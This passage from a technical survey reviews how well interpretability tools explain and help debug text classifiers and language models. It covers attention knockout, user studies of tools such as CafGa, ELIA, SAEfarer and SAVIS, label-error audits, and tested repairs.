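Masking can't show which route the information took either, because hiding "not" removes it from every route at once. The effect on the label is the same whether "not" reached [CLS] directly or through "good". The replacement test in *RIFT* has the same limitation. For the Qwen3 models, the best route on 87% of the lookup prompts jumped to the answer position at one particular layer (layer 20 of 28 in the smaller models, for example). The paper presents that layer as a hypothesis, and its experiments did not test it.

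Attention knockout can test a claim that information flows between two positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) sets the attention links between the positions to zero in chosen layers and measures the change in the prediction. Blocking a link that carries essential information should damage the prediction. The experiments blocked links in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) used the same approach to find where facts reach the last token, and found large drops in performance when links were blocked in layers 10 to 20.

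The same method could test a route in a BERT classifier. Suppose a tool draws a line from "not" to "good" in layer 4 and another from "good" to [CLS] in layer 9, and the logit for "negative" exceeds the logit for "positive" by 3.0. A tester would take four measurements:

| Blocked link | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| "good" reading "not" in layer 4 | 1.0 |
| [CLS] reading "good" in layer 9 | 0.5 |
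| Both | 0.5 |

These invented results support the route. If the information that moved from "not" to "good" in layer 4 can reach [CLS] only through the layer 9 link, blocking that link stops it, so blocking the layer 4 link as well changes nothing. A result of −0.5 with both links blocked would mean that some of the information also reached [CLS] by another route.

The test needs controls, because blocking any link disturbs the model. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how language models choose between named options, blocks links of other kinds in the same layers for comparison. In the BERT example, suitable controls would be a layer 4 link that the tool doesn't draw but that has a similar attention weight, and the link from "not" to "good" in other layers. If blocking those links lowered the difference just as much, the test would not show that the drawn route matters more than they do.

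A small effect is harder to interpret, because the same information may also pass from "not" to "good" in layer 5. Blocking the link in several neighbouring layers, and then in all layers, would show whether it matters anywhere.

The method of blocking also affects the result. If [CLS] attends to "good" with weight 0.5, "not" with 0.3 and everything else with 0.2, removing "not" before the softmax raises the other weights to about 0.71 and 0.29. The label might then change because [CLS] attends more to "good". Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids this but shortens the head's output vector. Both methods put the model in a state that didn't occur in training, so the objection to masking applies here too.

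Knockout also can't test the information that flows through residual connections, because it leaves them in place. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* that a significant part of the information flow in BERT passes through these connections instead of attention heads. Activation patching of a token's vector between two layers could test that part of a route.

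### Checking the picture against the scores

A display can distort correct scores. In the tool by DeRose and colleagues, for example, rounding can give two words with different influence scores the same number of circles. The developer can find such errors by comparing the display with the stored scores, without running more experiments on the classifier.

Software tests can catch errors in how a tool calculates its explanations. In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) present a Python library that explains text classifiers and language models. They test every function, run the library on more than 15 model architectures, and check its explanations on models they built by hand. The right explanation for a hand-built model is known from its design, so this last check can show whether the code does what its formula requires, but not whether the formula suits a trained model such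 as BERT.

The library supplies two faithfulness measures, deletion and insertion, for comparing explanations of a real classifier. It offers ten attribution methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and occlusion, which hides parts of the input. By default it scores whole words and explains logits rather than probabilities, because the softmax makes each class's probability depend on the others. A separate module looks for recurring patterns, or "concepts", in a classifier's [CLS] vectors. It has seven measures, which cover how well the concepts reconstruct the vectors, how few are active at once, how stable they are and how useful the explanations are. Both faithfulness measures for word scores are masking tests, so a user would still have to plant a shortcut or block a route separately.

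*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, a web application that draws a heatmap of how each input token influenced the text generated by OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the heatmap and a summary of its data and writes an explanation in plain language, adding another step that can introduce errors.

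ELIA then checks the explanation. Qwen splits its own text into separate claims. A program compares the numerical claims with the stored scores, and Qwen judges whether the more general ones are consistent with the data. The checker accepted 59 of 68 claims about plain gradients (87%), 56 of 61 about integrated gradients (92%) and 66 of 75 about occlusion (88%).

Eidt and Feldhus call this faithfulness, but it concerns how well the text matches the heatmap's data, not how well the heatmap matches OLMo-2. The check is also lenient. In one example, the explanation stated that a full stop in the prompt "strongly guided" the placement of a later one. The checker marked this as verified because the tokens' scores exceeded a threshold of 0.16, which doesn't show that the first full stop influenced the second. On another page, it accepted a summary of the early layers partly because the summary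 fitted the general principle that early layers handle grammar, so a claim like that could pass whatever this model's layers did.

### Whether users judge better

CafGa (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) displays a masking test next to the explanation. It works with prompted language models, including when they classify reviews, and needs no access to their layers. The user divides the text into words, phrases or sentences. The tool removes random combinations of these segments, collects ten model responses to each altered text, and estimates each segment's contribution as a Shapley value.

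CafGa draws a deletion curve and an insertion curve below the coloured text. The deletion curve shows how far the prediction moves from the original as the highest-ranked segments are removed, and the insertion curve shows how fast it returns as they are put back. The horizontal axis is measured in words instead of segments, so large segments don't gain an advantage. In one example, GPT-4o-mini correctly advised against sending a customer who won't eat raw meat to a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. When the user split the relevant sentences into phrases, the fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

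Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that this is somewhat circular, because the explanation and its test both come from removing text. A user who keeps changing the segments in the interface until the score rises may also end up with an explanation fitted to the test.

The user study of CafGa had two stages. In the first, ten people, six of whom had worked with machine learning, used the tool to explain one example from each of five tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or answering a question from several facts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced users rated ease of use at 5.0 and the novices at 3.0. Both groups found the tool helpful for understanding the model, with average ratings of 5.8 and 6.3.

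In the second stage, four people who work with AI compared explanations from the first stage with those of two automatic methods. Averaged over the tasks, they chose the human-made explanation as most helpful 64% of the time, and the automatic ones 28% and 8% of the time. They may have preferred it partly because it was easier to read, since people divide a text into natural phrases and the automatic methods often don't. The study did not test whether the chosen explanations helped people predict the model's behaviour better. Ratings of helpfulness may be a poor guide to this, since the novices struggled most with the tool but gave it the higher rating.

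ELIA's study included questions with right answers, unlike the feedback on Attention Flows and ViT-Explainer. Eighteen computer science undergraduates spent about an hour with the tool's three analysis pages and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and the most experienced users 100%. The correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not statistically significant.

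Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system reduced barriers for people with little experience. The scores don't establish this, because nobody answered the questions without the written explanations, and the questions may have been easy. Nearly everyone also scored close to full marks, so scores could differ little between people with more and less experience. Users often relied on the facilitator for context, and they rated the heatmap page lowest for ease of use, with a median of 3 out of 5.

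A stronger study could use the planted shortcuts. One group would examine a classifier with the tool, and a second would see only its inputs and labels. Participants would name the word that determines the label and predict what the classifier does without it. A third group could use the same interface with the scores shuffled among the words. If this group felt as well informed as the first but gave worse answers, the study would separate the value of the explanation from the appeal of the display.

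## Diagnosing a single misclassification

When a classifier labels the review "not good" as positive, the right fix depends on the cause. If no information about "not" reached the final [CLS] vector, retraining the classification head alone can't help, because the head has no other input. If the information reached the vector but the head weighted it too lightly, retraining the head might be enough. For other texts, the classifier may be right and the dataset's label wrong.

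### Four faults and the views that show them

| Fault | What the user would see | View that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| The decisive word never reached the classification representation | No route from "not" to [CLS], and a contribution near zero | Route diagram with token contributions |
| It arrived, but other words outweighed it | "Not" lowers the positive-minus-negative margin, but "good" raises it more | Signed contributions to the difference between two logits |
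| It arrived with the wrong sign | "Not" raises the margin | Signed contributions to the difference between two logits |
| The label is wrong | The highlighted words support the predicted class, and a reader agrees with it | The full text beside its label, or a plot of the dataset |

It is hard to establish that a route is missing. An attention graph may omit links that are weak individually but strong together. *RIFT* found that rollout favours early tokens in a decoder, and DecompX can give almost no attribution to a word that switches off a neuron. A more direct check is to replace "not" with "very" and compare the two final [CLS] vectors. If they are nearly identical, little information about the word reached [CLS]. If they differ but the margin stays the same, the information reached [CLS] in a form that the classification head doesn't use.

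Signed contributions can distinguish a word that was outweighed from one that counted towards the wrong class, which unsigned scores such as those from rollout or ALTI cannot. But a sign that looks wrong may not be an error. A classifier might handle "not good" correctly by turning the vector at "good" into evidence for "negative", while "not" makes a small contribution towards "positive". The user should therefore look at correctly labelled sentences of the same form before calling a sign wrong. Class curves like those in ViT-Explainer can also show the layer at which the wrong class took the lead, but not which word was responsible.

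No view of the flow can reveal a wrong label by itself, because the classifier computes the same result whatever label the dataset holds.

### A worked diagnosis

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels "not good" as positive, and a method such as DecompX divides the positive-minus-negative margin among the tokens. We leave out the separator token.

| Token | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
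| [CLS] | +0.1 |
| not | −0.9 |
| good | +1.4 |
| Total | +0.6 |

A margin of 0.6 gives "positive" a probability of about 65%. According to the table, "not" reached [CLS] with the right sign, but "good" outweighed it. The label would have reversed if the contribution from "not" had been below −1.5.

The table also implies a prediction. If the other contributions stay the same, masking "not" removes −0.9 from the total:

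$$0.6-(-0.9)=1.5$$

The probability of "positive" should then rise to about 82%. The user masks "not", runs the classifier again and reads the new margin.

If the measured margin is 1.5, it supports the diagnosis that the classifier treats "not" as evidence against "positive" but gives it too little weight. This test checks only the figure for "not". To check the figure for "good", the user would mask that word instead and expect a margin of 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8.

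If the measured margin is 0.65, masking "not" raised it by only 0.05 instead of 0.9. The user should then give up the claim that "good" outweighed a strong "not". There are three possible reasons for the small change:

- The classifier makes almost no use of "not", and the −0.9 comes from the method's rules for dividing the margin.
- Masking "not" also lowered the contribution of "good" to about 0.55, so two changes nearly cancelled.
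- The mask token, which is unusual input for a fine-tuned classifier, itself counted against "positive".

Deleting "not", or replacing it with several neutral words in turn, would be a better test than recomputing the contributions for the masked text, because those contributions must add up to 0.65 in any case. If the margin stays near 0.65 each time, the classifier treats "not good" much like plain "good". Comparing the [CLS] vectors would then show whether information about "not" failed to reach [CLS] or reached it without affecting the label.

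### Editing an input and comparing predictions

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presents LIT, a browser interface in which a user can select a text, view word scores and attention, edit the text and see the predictions for both versions side by side. Many earlier tools offered only part of this process, such as accuracy figures for a whole dataset or explanations of one example at a time. LIT can also generate variants, for example by substituting words or translating a sentence into another language and back, and it records which original each variant came from.

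One of their case studies concerns negation. They searched a set of film-review sentences for "not" and found 56, all of which their BERT classifier labelled correctly. To see whether this was robust, they chose the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The word scores highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. Both changes are in the direction we would expect from a model that combines the two words. But this tests the explanation of only one correct prediction, and it checks only the direction of each change, whereas the worked example above also compares the size of the change with the size of the score.

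LIT can compute accuracy for any group of examples, which helps to show whether a single error is part of a pattern. In another case study, Tenney and colleagues examined a model that decides which person a pronoun refers to. They selected sentences about occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was right for 83% of male pronouns but only 37.5% of female ones.

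### From one sentence to all similar ones

To check whether the fault in "not good" recurs, a user would proceed as follows:

1. Define the group exactly, for example as every sentence in which "not" comes directly before an adjective from a fixed list of positive ones.
2. Collect all such sentences, including those that the classifier labels correctly.
3. Compare the error rate with that of sentences that have the same adjectives without "not".
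4. Mask "not" in every sentence, and compare the measured changes in the margin with the predicted ones.

The correct cases matter as much as the errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the classifier mislabels 12 of the 200 sentences in the group (6%) and 6% of the comparison sentences. Negation is then not a special weakness, even if "good" outweighs "not" in all 12 errors. If "not" also contributes about −0.9 in the 188 correct sentences, a weak "not" can't distinguish the errors from the correct cases.

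*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that lets users define groups of examples with precise queries and rewrite every example in a group by rule. The paper applies it to BiDAF, an older model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. In one case, BiDAF named John Debney instead of Murray Gold as the creator of a *Doctor Who* theme. An obvious explanation is that another person's name in the passage distracted the model, and four of the ten specialists in the user study independently proposed this kind of explanation.

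Distractors, which are wrong entities of the same type as the answer, hardly made questions harder on average. The model was correct on 79% of questions whose passages contained them, and on 80% of all questions with an entity as the answer. Distractors had seemed to explain 192 errors, 5.7% of the total, because in each one the model had chosen a wrong name, date or other entity of the right type.

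Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrong answer in each of the 192 passages with a meaningless symbol. The model found the right answer in 91 cases, chose another wrong answer in 56, and still selected the same place in 45. So the distractor was responsible for about half the errors it seemed to explain. The participants who had believed the explanation rejected or revised it after building similar groups.

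Vague definitions make false explanations harder to detect. In the same study, participants tried to reproduce "imprecise answer boundaries", an error category from an earlier paper, which came from a sample of 50 errors that researchers sorted by hand. The participants' versions covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of all errors, yet they rated the accuracy of their own versions at 4.8 out of 5 on average.

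*iSEA* (2022) points out that writing such queries requires users to suspect a cause in advance. Its tool automatically finds groups of texts with high error rates, so users can start from those. These groups could reveal recurring faults that nobody suspected, but a high error rate in texts that contain a word doesn't show that the word causes the errors.

Even several successful edits may leave an explanation incomplete. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an automated investigator to explain unexpected behaviour in generative language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. The investigator ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour, but the researchers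 consider many of its explanations likely to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, and rely on the measured outcomes instead. A diagnosis based on a flow diagram and a single masked word has much less support than these explanations.

### SAEfarer: ranking features by their errors

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) use SAEfarer, a tool from September 2026, to search a classifier's hidden states for themes that often appear in texts it gets wrong. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a long list of numbers, called features, only a few of which can be active at once. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable theme, such as sports statistics.

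Their main example is a BERT model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The autoencoder turns each token's hidden state at one layer, a vector of 768 numbers, into 6,144 features, of which exactly eight are active. An article activates a feature if at least one of its tokens does. For each feature $f$, SAEfarer collects the set $D_f$ of articles that activate it and compares their predicted and true labels. To rank the features by a particular error, such as predicting class $a$ when the label is $b$, it computes

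$$s_f(a,b)=\frac{\text{number of articles in }D_f\text{ with prediction }a\text{ and label }b}{\text{number of articles in }D_f}$$

The user can also leave either class unspecified, for example to rank features by their overall error rate. A high score may be based on very few articles. If a feature is active in three articles and one contains the error, it scores 33% and ranks above a feature with 15 such errors in 50 articles. Users therefore also need the table's separate column, which shows how often each feature is active.

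The interface runs in a Jupyter notebook and has three tabs. One summarises the model and its errors. Another lists the features and lets the user rank and filter them. The third shows a single feature, with the text snippets that activate it most strongly, a table of predicted against true labels, and a chart of how class probabilities vary with the feature's strength. A text box lets the user check whether a new sentence activates the feature.

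In the examples, a feature for sports statistics appears mostly in correctly labelled Sports articles. Another is associated with Sci/Tech articles that the model labels as Business. But features can also respond to text outside their main theme. One that responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle also responds weakly to "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. The rankings count weak and strong responses equally, a limitation that Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge.

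Five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier with SAEfarer. They gave the tool an average score of 79 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale. They found the rankings helpful, but some questioned the quality of the features. Most also wanted to see all the features active in a given text, which SAEfarer didn't offer. Someone would need that view to start from a single misclassified article.

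The rankings show only correlation. A feature may be active in misclassified articles without reaching the final [CLS] vector or affecting the label. To test the Business feature, a user could set it to zero in those articles and measure the change in the Business-minus-Sci/Tech margin. Kerrigan and colleagues did not run this test or try any repair.

Some evidence also suggests that features of this kind don't help people or programs anticipate a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues asked a language model to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Sparse-autoencoder features did not make its predictions more accurate, and neither did two tools that describe hidden states in words. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests with deliberately implanted behaviour. The experiment used generative models and an automated predictor, so a person studying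 a classifier with four labels might do better.

### When the label is wrong

SAEfarer's participants found some features with high error rates where the model's errors seemed reasonable. They saw only snippets, so they couldn't tell whether the model's prediction or the dataset's label was wrong. Showing the full article would often settle this.

Wrong labels in the training data are harder to notice because a classifier that trains for long enough learns to reproduce them. They then look like correct predictions. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, propose an audit that still works at this stage. It uses the gradient $g_i(y)$ of the loss for training example $i$ with label $y$, with respect to some of the model's weights. The audit keeps the pattern of this gradient and discards its overall size:

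$$q_i(y)=\frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y)\rVert_1}$$

When a model learns a wrong label, the gradient shrinks towards zero, but this factor cancels in the division. The audit compares each example's pattern with the average pattern of every class and finds the closest class other than the one the example is labelled with. It then recomputes the pattern with that class as the label. If the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the original class, the audit flags the example and proposes the new label.

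On an image dataset with many human labelling errors, and after the models had learned nearly all the wrong labels, the audit's score ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one 94% to 96% of the time. The loss and two gradient-based scores did so 73% to 76% of the time. The audit also had the highest score in all nine text settings among methods that use only the final model. Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy image settings, by 11.5 points on average, while removing the same number of random examples did not.

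The audit misses most wrong labels that are easily confused with the correct ones. In a dataset with 100 classes, it found 54% of wrong labels from a group of classes unrelated to the correct one, but only 28% of those from the same group. It may therefore miss a wrong label on a news article that falls between Business and Sci/Tech. Li and colleagues tested the audit on training examples, so a person still has to judge a disputed label in a test set.

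### SAVIS and the time taken to find errors

Seo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models*, measured whether a display helps people find errors. Their tool, SAVIS, groups attention by sentence so that a long document fits in one picture. For sentences $S_a$ and $S_b$, the score is the largest attention weight between any of their tokens, in any head $h$ and layer $l$:

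$$\mathrm{ISA}(S_a,S_b)=\max_{h,\,l}\ \max_{i\in S_a,\,j\in S_b}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

Each dot represents a pair of sentences, and its colour shows their score. Hovering over a dot displays the sentences, and the user can then inspect the attention between their tokens. In a model with 28 layers of 16 heads, there are 179,200 attention weights between two 20-token sentences, and a single weight determines the score. Using one weight keeps strong links visible, but one head that attends to a full stop can make two sentences look closely related.

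Twenty participants looked for errors made by the language model Gemma 7B and revised its prompt to correct them. The model judged attitudes such as trust and satisfaction in 100 public comments on a US environmental law and 230 Amazon reviews. The table gives averages for the public comments, where accuracy started at 77.5%. BertViz and Dodrio are earlier attention viewers.

| Tool | Errors found | Minutes per error | Final accuracy |
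|---|---|---|---|
| SAVIS | 7.2 | 7.9 | 88.5% |
| BertViz | 5.3 | 11.5 | 86.3% |
| SAVIS with BertViz | 8.8 | 8.3 | 91.8% |
| Dodrio | 6.9 | 8.8 | 87.8% |
| No visualisation | 1.5 | 46.3 | 83.1% |

On the Amazon reviews, participants took 7.4 minutes per error with SAVIS, 11.6 with BertViz and 42.9 without a visualisation. These results measure task performance, unlike ratings of helpfulness. But SAVIS was only about a minute faster per error than Dodrio on each dataset. In a 60-minute session, the time per error largely follows from the number of errors found, so the two measures are not independent evidence.

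Seo and colleagues don't define what counted as finding an error or explain how they assigned participants to tools. If the same people used several tools on the same comments, practice could have affected the results. The study also had no condition with shuffled attention scores, so part of the benefit may have come from a convenient layout of the sentences.

### Repairs that someone tested

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) surveys work that uses people's feedback on explanations to fix models. Work that starts by tracing an individual error through a transformer is much rarer. A search for published examples that include a repair and a retest found two, both in the SAVIS paper.

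In one case, public-relations practitioners examined a comment in "strong support" of an environmental law, which the model rated as showing no trust. The sentence expressing support had a score of only 0.06 when the model gave its rating. The practitioners changed the prompt to ask for intermediate reasoning, and average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 94%. In the other case, they concluded that the model misread reversed conditions, as in reviews that begin "I would have given 5 stars if". They replaced reversed conditions in the prompt with direct ones, and accuracy rose from 82.5% to 89.9%.

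The new prompts clearly worked better on those texts, but Seo and colleagues report no test on others. The improvement is also weak evidence for the first diagnosis, because asking for intermediate reasoning might help with many kinds of error besides overlooking the first sentence.

Stronger tests come from studies that repaired a systematic bias instead of a single error. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers traced its predictions to 67 sparse-autoencoder features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. On a balanced set of men and women, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Retraining raised it to 93.1%, about the same as the 93.0% reached by a classifier trained on balanced data.

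The researchers chose the features without needing balanced data, so the test was fair. When they instead used the balanced data to find the 55 features most responsible for the gender bias, accuracy was also 88.5%. Human judgement therefore worked as well as selection based on the right answers. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) applies another feature-selection method to the same task.

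Two studies examine how the background of a bird photograph can mislead CLIP about the species. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) removes the direct effect of attention heads associated with the misleading property and measures accuracy again. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) finds that some heads represent the link between background and species, while others represent the background itself. A repair has to target the heads that represent the link, because removing the background heads would erase knowledge that the model may need for other tasks.

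Automated methods don't need a human diagnosis. In *AtPatch*, Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026) correct abnormal attention while the model runs, without changing its weights. In a preliminary experiment, they used a vision transformer with a planted fault that made a small pattern in the image force a particular label. When they set all attention to the pattern's patches to zero in 100 images where the pattern had worked, it still forced the label in only 3. When they instead set attention to other patches to zero, one patch at a time, the pattern still forced the label in an average of 99.3 images. This comparison is good evidence that attention to the pattern caused the errors.

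*RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) repairs a chosen type of error by adjusting 472 weights in the last feed-forward network of a vision transformer. Across 18 types of error, the method corrected an average of 74.7% of the target errors on new images and spoiled 1.5% of the previously correct predictions. The second percentage applies to far more images. For the most common confusion between two classes in one dataset, the repair corrected about 20 of 21 errors but spoiled about 80 of some 9,100 correct predictions (0.9%). These figures leave out any other errors the repair corrected, so they don't show whether overall accuracy rose or fell.
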